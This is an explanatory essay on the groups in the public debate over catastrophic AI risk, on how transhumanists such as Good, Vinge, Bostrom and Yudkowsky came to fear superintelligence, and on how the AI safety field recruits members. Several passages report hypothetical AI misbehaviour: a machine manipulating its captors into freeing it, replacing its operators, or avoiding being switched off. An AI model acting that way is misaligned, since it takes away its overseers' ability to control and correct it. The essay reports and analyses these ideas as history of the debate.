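# The Communities and Worldviews Behind the Public Debate on the Risks of Advanced AI

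## The groups in the debate and the terms they use

In mid-September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development, the United States Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Trump administration had chosen effective altruism, a philosophical movement, as its opponent in an argument about AI regulation. Trump said of the danger that "the whole thing is a hoax."

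Several groups are behind the public debate over whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Others grew out of futurist mailing lists, university research on discrimination, venture capital, populist politics and the churches. The groups disagree about how dangerous AI is and what the danger is. They also use the same terms in different ways, which makes the debate harder for outsiders to follow.

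### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Some people instead define it by the share of economically useful work a system can do, and others doubt that anyone can measure "intelligence" at all. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

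The terms "existential" and "p(doom)" are associated more with AI safety researchers than with AI ethics researchers. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, a study of the dispute between the two groups, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note that the ethics side uses "existential" more broadly, for anything that threatens the existence of a particular person or community. They add that people on all sides have attacked p(doom) as subjective, alarmist and unscientific.

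Plainer terms can also be misleading. Calling discrimination a "near-term" harm suggests that it will soon go away and that the people who study it are short-sighted. If "safety" refers only to preventing extinction, a biased policing tool is not a safety problem, even for the people it flags. "Ethics" is an odd name for only one camp, since effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, are also positions in moral philosophy. "Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what people want, but the term doesn't specify which people.

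A worldview is a person's background assumptions about how the world changes and what counts as evidence. An epistemic community is a network of people who share values and ways of establishing knowledge, and whose advice policymakers seek. Bristow and colleagues use this term for the people involved in AI alignment who want to reduce existential risk. Populists also have a worldview, but their influence comes from votes and protests, and policymakers rarely ask them for technical advice.

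### Who fears what

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* counts people as a group if they see AI as more than a new product, share core assumptions, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as conferences, funders and online forums. (Justen discloses at the start that the journalism centre he works for receives money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder in and around effective altruism.) Some important voices in the debate do not meet all of these criteria.

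Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming and that people should act deliberately to make its arrival go well. Both groups traditionally feared a lack of progress, which meant more disease and death. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is their best-known optimist. The best known of those who came to worry about advanced AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in a 1990s transhumanist mailing list along with a future co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

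The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, which is devoted to better reasoning and has long been concerned with AI risk. Many of its members fear that someone will build an uncontrollable superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this fear most starkly and want development to stop. Soares told Kaste (2025), a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, that time to prevent humanity's destruction is running out. Effective altruists came to a similar worry through charity. If future people count morally, then extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, and preventing it is a good use of money. The philosopher Toby Ord made that case in a book, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has by Justen's count directed more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016. Effective altruists more often ask for research, regulation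 and careful companies than for a halt. The AI safety community consists of these two movements and other researchers, funders and advocates who give priority to catastrophic risks.

The AI ethics community prioritizes harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and wants governments to hold companies accountable for them now. Its leading figures include Meredith Whittaker; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; and Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over the risks of large language models. Gebru and a collaborator coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they consider a single ideology behind the pursuit of AGI.

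Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. They argue that slower progress means losing lives that better AI would have saved, and that safety rules enlarge the state and shield big companies from start-ups. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote their most widely read manifesto. The investor David Sacks, a member of Trump's circle, holds a related view. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he says of the current fears, "I think this is becoming a panic."

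Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, call AI a "normal technology". They mean that it will bring large changes, as electricity and the internet did, but that governments should not plan around an impending superintelligence. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power, and would rather make institutions resilient to accidents and misuse. Justen leaves them off the list of tribes because nobody runs conferences or lobbies on behalf of the idea, though their April 2025 essay became a standard point of comparison.

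Populists see AI as the latest case of corporate elites gathering power at everyone else's expense, according to Qureshi's (2026) summary of an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun. Sun found that people in the United States have mostly expressed this view through protests and votes against data centres. Populists want their jobs and children protected and a share in the gains. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, speaks for them on the right and Senator Bernie Sanders on the left.

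Religious bodies have no common spokesman, but the most prominent religious voice is Pope Leo XIV. Within days of his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Religious groups worry more that machines will devalue human life and work than that they will kill people, and they usually demand that humans keep moral responsibility for what machines do.

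The AI companies say they fear misuse, loss of control and less careful rivals, and they want to keep building. Beyond that, they disagree. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists what their leaders proposed over two weeks in July 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued for open models, saying they give more tools to the people who defend computer systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips.

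### Why "doomers" and "boomers" will not do

Press accounts often reduce the debate to two camps. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, an article about the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, divided the industry into "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", who want to press ahead. The magazine Prospect drew a similar line between doomers and accelerationists.

The division into doomers and boomers reflects a real quarrel inside Silicon Valley, but both camps believe that AI is about to become enormously powerful, so it leaves out anyone who doubts this. The reaction to an open letter from March 2023 shows the problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the most deeply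 felt criticism came from researchers on the social harms of AI, who said the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored the harm the industry was already doing. A two-camp division would group these critics with the boomers, even though they are among the industry's harshest opponents.

The exchange fits a second two-sided picture, ethics against safety. Tension between those two communities was already several years old, and open letters and press attention made it more visible. Bristow and colleagues argue against this picture. They grant that the two communities differ, above all in how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. But both communities believe that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, both want robust regulation, and they support many of the same proposals. Accelerationists, open-source programmers, security professionals, regulators,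 libertarians and people in poorer countries fall outside both communities, and political loyalties cut across all of these groups. The essay relies on examples and does not count how many people hold which mixture of views. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every accusation the essay records. These limits hardly affect the main claim, since even a modest number of people who fit neither community is enough to show that a division into two is inadequate.

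Three groups describe the debate better than two, though their proponents disagree about who belongs in the third. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) divides the debate into doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk about China and national security. The essay openly sides with the reformers. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Fortune, 2023) has Andreessen's wish to build without restraint as the third position. *AI Triad*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, consists of accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. None of these schemes has an obvious place for religious leaders or for voters who object to a local data centre.

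The camps are also less uniform than their names suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, but more of them disagreed with standard views than the interviewer had expected. The sample is too small to show how common such disagreement is. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a split between people who think superintelligence is inevitable, and so want their own company or country to build it first and safely, and people who want nobody to race for it. Opinions of Anthropic divide along similar lines. Some see the company as the careful developer that may prevent a catastrophe, while others, especially those around Yudkowsky, see it as hypocritical.

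### Who sides with whom

Allies on one question are often opponents on the next. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from 2023, takes the Munk Debate of that year as its example. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Against them stood Yann LeCun, who thought the technology's problems solvable and its promise vast, and Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that AI could become so powerful in the near term and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation. LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team for reasons that hardly fit together. The post then imagines debates on other motions, and each time a different group ends up alone:

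| Motion | AI safety community | AI ethics researchers and other sceptics of AGI | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research poses an existential threat | Yes | No | No |
| Something like AGI is likely within five years | Yes | No | Yes |
| Over-regulation is a greater danger than under-regulation | No | No | Yes |

This table is one writer's judgment, not based on a survey, and it classifies positions better than people. Commenters immediately objected that Bengio worries about both extinction and powerful people misusing AI, and that the table has no column for the heads of the AI companies, who call the technology dangerous and build it anyway. The writer largely accepted these objections and added that Mitchell had since conceded in an interview that existential risk is possible, only less pressing than other problems.

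Some of the pairings have since changed. By September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies were calling for slower development and urgent federal legislation, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On regulation, they now agreed with the AI safety community and disagreed with a government that had adopted much of the accelerationists' argument.

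The political parties do not line up with the groups in the table either. In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to pass a measure that would have punished states for regulating AI. Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Groups that share an aim can also disagree about how to achieve it, as Justen shows with the phrase "beat China". AI safety advocates and national-security hawks use it to argue for denying China advanced chips, while the technology investors around Trump use it to argue for selling chips freely, so that other countries come to depend on American hardware.

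### Motives and truth

Many people in this debate have an interest in its outcome, but their motives don't settle whether their arguments are right. The companies are the easiest to accuse of self-interest. Bristow and colleagues observe that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators suspect the two companies of courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Even if all of this is true, the danger could still be real. Likewise, accelerationists with money in AI may be right that the fears are overblown, and a person with nothing to gain can be sincerely wrong.

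Why people hold a belief is a separate question from whether it is true, and evidence about their reasons bears on its truth only under certain conditions. For each group, it helps to ask how members come to their view of the danger, and then whether belonging to the group pushes their estimates away from what the evidence supports. A group can also gain influence without being right, so how it gets its view in front of governments, companies, voters and the press is another separate question.

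## How transhumanists came to fear the technology they hoped for

Many of the people who did most to spread the fear of superintelligence had first wanted it built. Several still do, provided it can be made safe. Their reasoning goes back to a 1960s argument for building superintelligence quickly.

### Good's explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

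The filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He says they also usually omit the proviso that the machine would be our last invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

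Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better machine, but not how much better or how soon. That depends on how hard each further step is, and Good was guessing about that. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) supposed that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, we could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, we could then build "the baby Newton and better". If the later steps get harder instead of easier, progress might still be slow even if machines took over the whole job of improving machines.

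In 1959 Good wrote that an intelligence explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was warning against relying on the off switch, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes these passages in a timeline of early ideas about AI catastrophe.

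Late in life Good changed his mind about the need to build ultraintelligent machines quickly. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should have been "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it only after Good's death, from Good's former assistant. The note can hardly have influenced anyone, but it shows that Good came to fear the technology he had hoped for without having a movement to defend.

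Turing and Norbert Wiener had already raised this worry without having any transhumanist aims. In 1951 Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that a learning machine may act too fast for its makers to step in, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. His warning is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem, and it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

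### Vinge, the Extropians and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said it might never come, for instance if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed.

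Vinge thought that if superintelligence could be built, it would be. Automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also didn't think people could keep a superintelligence locked up. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour unsafe machines. Vinge named human extinction as one possible result and thought others might be more frightening.

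He put some hope in a different route, improving human intelligence through networks and better interfaces with computers. But he also argued that the technology might kill us and that nobody could prevent its arrival, two claims that would continue to appear together for decades. Anyone who accepts both can only try to influence how the technology arrives.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already reached an optimistic conclusion from similar premises. In 1988 he conceded that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but recommended developing them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would strike sooner or later, and that a fast-growing, technically able culture would have the best chance of surviving it.

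The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s. They wanted faster technological progress without government interference. They launched a mailing list in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, it carried the first versions of many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so there is little public record of the years when some of those ideas took shape.

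Ray Kurzweil brought the optimistic view of the singularity to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and predicted that the singularity would arrive around 2045. Kurzweil discussed dangers too, but he expected people to merge with their machines and become superintelligent themselves. On this view, there is much less reason to worry about what a separate superintelligence might do to us.

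### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom came to worry about the risk while part of organised transhumanism. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He still held transhumanism's original hope for technology. In his essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", he argued that many people would be better off if technology made them posthuman, as the philosopher Stefan Sorgner recounts in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*

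Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks provided the vocabulary for this fear. One of its examples was a superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goal. The paper's definition of existential risk reflects his transhumanism, because it includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. By that definition, a humanity that lived comfortably for a million years but never developed the technologies Bostrom thought it capable of would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

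A year later, in a paper called "Astronomical Waste", he worked out what this implied for someone who wants as many good lives as possible. If our descendants could settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, then doing so one second earlier would bring about more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional human lives. That looks like an overwhelming reason to speed technology up. But galaxies last for billions of years, and anything we do now can hasten or delay settlement by decades at most. Over a future of a billion years, one percentage point less risk of losing everything is worth

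0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

of delay. So Bostrom advised such a person to put safety first and speed a distant second.

This is the clearest case of transhumanists' hope turning into fear. The bigger the future a transhumanist expects, the more there is to lose, and the less a short delay matters. However, the calculation depends heavily on the assumptions that merely possible people count as much as actual people and that we can tell which actions reduce the risk. It also doesn't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

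Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew on Yudkowsky's work, argues that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, and that a machine with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The book made worry about such machines respectable well beyond futurist circles. Bostrom still wanted AI to be developed, though some readers took him for an opponent of it. In 2015 he said "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

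### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's change was sharper, and he described it in a series of essays from 2008. According to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. That November, aged 17, he advertised a web page to fellow transhumanists in an email, *Sites* (1996). The page gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

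This made sense to him because he believed both that machine intelligence could go far beyond ours and that a mind that much more intelligent would also be morally better. When somebody asked how he knew it would be morally better, he thought they were in denial. To him, ethics obviously took intelligence, since a chimpanzee couldn't understand the prisoner's dilemma.

By 1997 he wanted a proof. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs it, with evident pain. Say there is a probability *p* that life has a meaning. If it has none, all outcomes are worth the same, and that possibility drops out of any comparison between building superintelligence and not building it. What remains is

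*p* × (value of building − value of not building, if life has a meaning).

As long as *p* is above zero, its size does not affect which option is best. Humans have argued about the meaning of life for millennia without settling it, so we should build something intelligent enough to find the answer. If the machine wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do, and the objection fails in both cases.

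The cancelling is valid, but the difference inside the brackets is positive only if the machine does what is right once it has discovered what that is. Yudkowsky had assumed this without noticing. He thought any mind that worked out what it should do would be moved to do it. But a machine could understand exactly what people value and have no tendency to act on it, much as a person can understand the rules of a religion without following them.

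Yudkowsky kept pursuing superintelligence for the time being, partly because he feared that nanotechnology would produce terrible weapons before superintelligence could arrive to help. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) aimed to reach the Singularity between 2005 and 2010 and proposed an institution to work toward it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July 2000. He had also taken over the label "Singularitarian" from the man who coined it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he reserved it for people who think greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to create it. Kurzweil later applied it to anyone who had understood the Singularity and reflected on what it meant for their own life.

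The belief that a superintelligence would be benevolent faded gradually. By 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* was treating benevolence as something designers had to build in. He still saw this as a precaution, a reason to choose a design you were sure would be friendly over one you were unsure about. He had not yet accepted that a superintelligence might turn everything within reach into paperclips.

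His own unfinished science-fiction story finally convinced him. Its plot, he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, involved a physical effect that forced the future towards a particular outcome without any mind behind it. He had long thought about two things that produce very unlikely results, natural selection and human intelligence. The effect in the story gave him a third, and he looked for what all three had in common. He called them optimization processes, meaning anything that restricts the future to a small part of what is possible.

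On this view, intelligence has no wisdom or decency built into it. An optimizer needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a ranking of those outcomes, and the ranking can be anything. Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone and filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates this conclusion to late 2002. After reaching it, he stopped planning to write the code and admitted that he didn't know how to do it safely.

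He still believed in the power of machine intelligence. "The part about intelligence being the lever that lifts worlds is the same," he wrote in 2008. His view changed so drastically because he kept this belief and gave up only the one about benevolence. Had he doubted both, he would have expected the technology to disappoint. Instead, he came to fear that the machine he had hoped would save humanity would destroy it.

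Without that premise, Yudkowsky can conclude only that a superintelligence might want anything. To call it lethal by default, he also needs to show that the goals we could live with are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that developers are unlikely to hit them through ordinary competence. He compared people who wanted to go ahead regardless to lottery players asking how anyone could be sure they wouldn't win. The comparison is only partly fair, since developers don't pick goals at random, and how much their methods improve the odds is an empirical question. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel accepted that AGI might be an existential risk but complained that he had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the institute's much stronger claim.

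Yudkowsky's account has obvious weaknesses as history. He wrote it about six years after the events, was unsure of their order, and could not stand to reread his old work. One commenter remembered most of the change as happening a year earlier. Documents from the time, including the 1996 email and the 2001 design, do confirm the direction of the change. By May 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the AI he had in mind. These documents cannot prove that the unfinished story caused the change.

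### From a mailing list to DeepMind

The Singularity Institute changed with its founder. In the early 2000s it was raising money to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed "to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion." It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

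From 2006 to 2012, optimists and worriers still met at the Singularity Summits, conferences that the institute ran and Kurzweil helped to start. The investor Peter Thiel funded both the institute and the summits. In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI at length with Robin Hanson, an economist and another veteran of transhumanist circles, on a blog they shared. Hanson doubted that a single system would suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world, which was the weak step in Good's argument.

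Yudkowsky's writing for that blog became the basis of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. He thought he had believed something dangerous for six years because he held his own ideas to a lower standard than other people's, and much of the site's founding material is advice on avoiding that mistake. He banned discussion of AI and the Singularity for the first few months so that the community would form around reasoning, but the subjects of AI and reasoning didn't stay separate for long.

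The same network helped create the companies that now build the technology. In 2008 Shane Legg, a researcher long involved in the network, told Yudkowsky in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that his strategy was risky. Legg wrote that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that safety was not a separate module to add later, and that he had to stop thinking about rivals to see the problem at all.

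Two years later Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit and approached Thiel there, and he became an early investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded of the danger of advanced AI, also invested early. Sam Altman has since said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Some of these people believed it was better for careful developers to build AGI than careless ones, while others mainly wanted AGI to be built.

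Effective altruism arrived at about the same time, from the world of charity. Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to raise money for the world's poor, had already written a philosophy paper with Bostrom. The reasoning for helping poor people far away extended easily to future people. If distance in space doesn't make a person's life matter less, perhaps distance in time doesn't either, and then Bostrom's arithmetic applies.

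Some people were slower to fear advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. Within a few years he regarded advanced AI as a leading priority and was running Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

### Persuasion or protection?

Insiders say they came to fear the technology because a good argument changed their minds. Mollie Gleiberman gives a much less flattering explanation in *Effective Altruism* (2023), a University of Antwerp working paper that is part of a planned doctoral thesis. She calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists recast their programme as a humanitarian mission, which she names "transhumanitarianism", because the Extropians' politics and boundless optimism had become an embarrassment.

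She distinguishes two versions of the pitch. In one, the technologies save lives. The anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, for example, calculated that curing ageing would do more good than feeding the starving. The other is built on existential risk. She argues that it worked better because of what the communications scholar Vincent Mosco calls inoculation, in which a movement makes itself harder to attack by admitting the flaws in its project before anyone else does. People who warn of unsafe superintelligence look responsible, but they also draw the debate away from whether anyone should build it.

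Her best documentary evidence is a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, a leading transhumanist. Hughes urged the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and fairly shared. This was an explicit plan to win support, partly by talking about safety. She also shows that the goals hardly changed. The Extropians' wish list overlaps considerably with the projects that effective altruists later funded, and Open Philanthropy gave more than $8 million to anti-ageing research. It also granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, citing safety, and OpenAI later set off an industry-wide race.

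This is good evidence that the aims persisted and that safety money sometimes sped up the technology, but much weaker evidence about motive. Hughes was not writing for Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and *Creating Friendly AI* had appeared the year before his paper. Good and Vinge had written about extinction before the Extropians' reputation became a problem. Karnofsky's early rejection of the institute is also hard to reconcile with the Trojan horse argument, since he later controlled more of the money than anyone else in the movement except its donors. Gleiberman herself allows that some of the acceleration may have been inadvertent, which fits badly with a deliberate strategy.

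The insiders' version has a weakness too, because people are poor judges of why they changed their minds, and an institute that lives on donations benefits from a founder with a conversion story. Still, the change also put Yudkowsky at a disadvantage, because he had to tell a field that respected working code that he wasn't ready to write any.

Both accounts can be right if they answer different questions. The argument may well have persuaded Yudkowsky, while its respectability helps explain why universities and billionaires took it up after ignoring the Extropians. Wiener's version of the problem would need an answer even if every transhumanist had acted in bad faith.

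Later events count against the stronger form of Gleiberman's thesis. She quotes Soares writing in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out, but by 2025 he and Yudkowsky were campaigning to stop its development, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to protect it. She is right, though, that they never gave up the older dream. Yudkowsky was already saying in December 2002 that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and he and Soares now hope that a halt would allow time for that work.

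## How the AI safety community recruits members and forms a shared view

Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed their fears of superintelligence over years of argument with fellow transhumanists. People who join the AI safety community today can read the arguments, join reading groups, and find mentors, grants and employers. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues studied how this works in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024).

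Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student at an American university who cares about the ethics of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and chooses a career in reducing the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends spare time reading safety papers on the same forums. Later, the student notices that the community that influenced these choices is also changing how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

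An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group of researchers decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who establish facts in different ways. Ahmed and colleagues apply it to four activities in the AI safety community: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In a summary for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, a good forum post can both present research and help its writer get a job.

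Ahmed and colleagues describe practices rather than count people, so they can't tell how many members followed the student's path, or what those members would have believed otherwise. They also write as outsiders with a position of their own. Ahmed had worked at the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the industry's present harms. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast interview, the editors of the journal issue explain that they gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, then had the authors review one another in what one editor called a "supportive peer review process". The study therefore had sympathetic reviewers, which critics also complain about in AI safety research.

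### From the reading group to the forum

Student groups exist partly because recruiting others can seem like a way to multiply one's own impact. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post by someone inside the field, explains that newcomers who bring in two people like themselves can think of their impact as doubled. The post calls this a pyramid scheme argument and points out that if everyone acted on it, nobody would be left to do the research. This reasoning also gives organisers a reason to count recruits, and the count includes people who have misunderstood the argument.

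*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes how some members of reading groups defer, meaning they adopt a belief because people they trust hold it, without checking the reasons themselves. Some skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Others notice that they are confused and accept the conclusions anyway. The post also considers a defence of deference, that people may do useful work without understanding for themselves why the problem matters. That seems right for an engineer fixing a specific fault, but less convincing for someone choosing which faults to look for, because that choice depends on the argument they skipped.

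Students learn how to argue, as well as what to think, on the forums. Posts on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, can get detailed replies within days, which few academic journals can match. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, newcomers get into the Alignment Forum by winning existing members' trust, for example with good posts on LessWrong, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Researchers who have never written for LessWrong therefore start at a disadvantage, however good their published work.

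Career advice also conveys whom to admire. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the community values "wizard power", such as original research, more than "king power", the ability to raise money and organise people. It cites 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism and whose podcast mostly features researchers. In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI, so people who seek its general advice about doing good are now more likely to hear about AI first.

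People can form friendships in the community before they agree with its ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix about people in effective altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Those who get more involved tend to share its priorities. In 2022 data presented in a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, highly engaged effective altruists ranked AI risk higher than less engaged ones did. Involvement may have persuaded them, or people who already agreed may have been the ones who stayed. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

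### Forecasts, papers and prizes

Forecasting turns the student's worry into a date and a probability. Two people who both call AI "dangerous" can then find out whether they mean 2% or 50%. But a forecast can also discourage the slow work that might have tested it. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

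The forecast a student relies on also affects their plans. In early 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* compared three estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. The median was 2047 in a survey of 1,714 AI researchers, 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 on Manifold, a prediction market. The questions were worded differently, so the gap is not purely a difference of opinion. Even so, a student who used the date from either website would have planned for human-level AI about fifteen years sooner than one who used the survey.

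The next step is a first research project. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends starting with MATS or SPAR, two programmes that pair newcomers with mentors, and then moving to institutes that offer longer fellowships. Applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and by 2025 its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. A good mentor passes on technique and a sense of which questions count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the obvious definition would cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but that researchers tend to describe the field in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems.

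Prizes and grants bring in people who never joined a reading group. Funders associated with effective altruism have offered $100,000 in prizes for papers at one conference symposium, and $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI. Prizes this large make a question seem important before anyone has answered it. Ahmed gave Hendrix the example of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which paid for computer science professors to take a break from teaching and do safety research. She said some of them thought of the money as just a grant from somewhere. The fund closed when the exchange went bankrupt in 2022, but the community kept growing.

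Ahmed also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She compared this unfavourably with the rules that make researchers disclose money from tobacco companies. She gave no figure for how common the advice was. Disclosing these links takes little effort, though, and a researcher who expects readers to weigh their evidence fairly has little reason not to do it.

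### How many there are, and who they are

If all goes well, the student gets a job in the field. A count from September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, with most of the increase after 2020.

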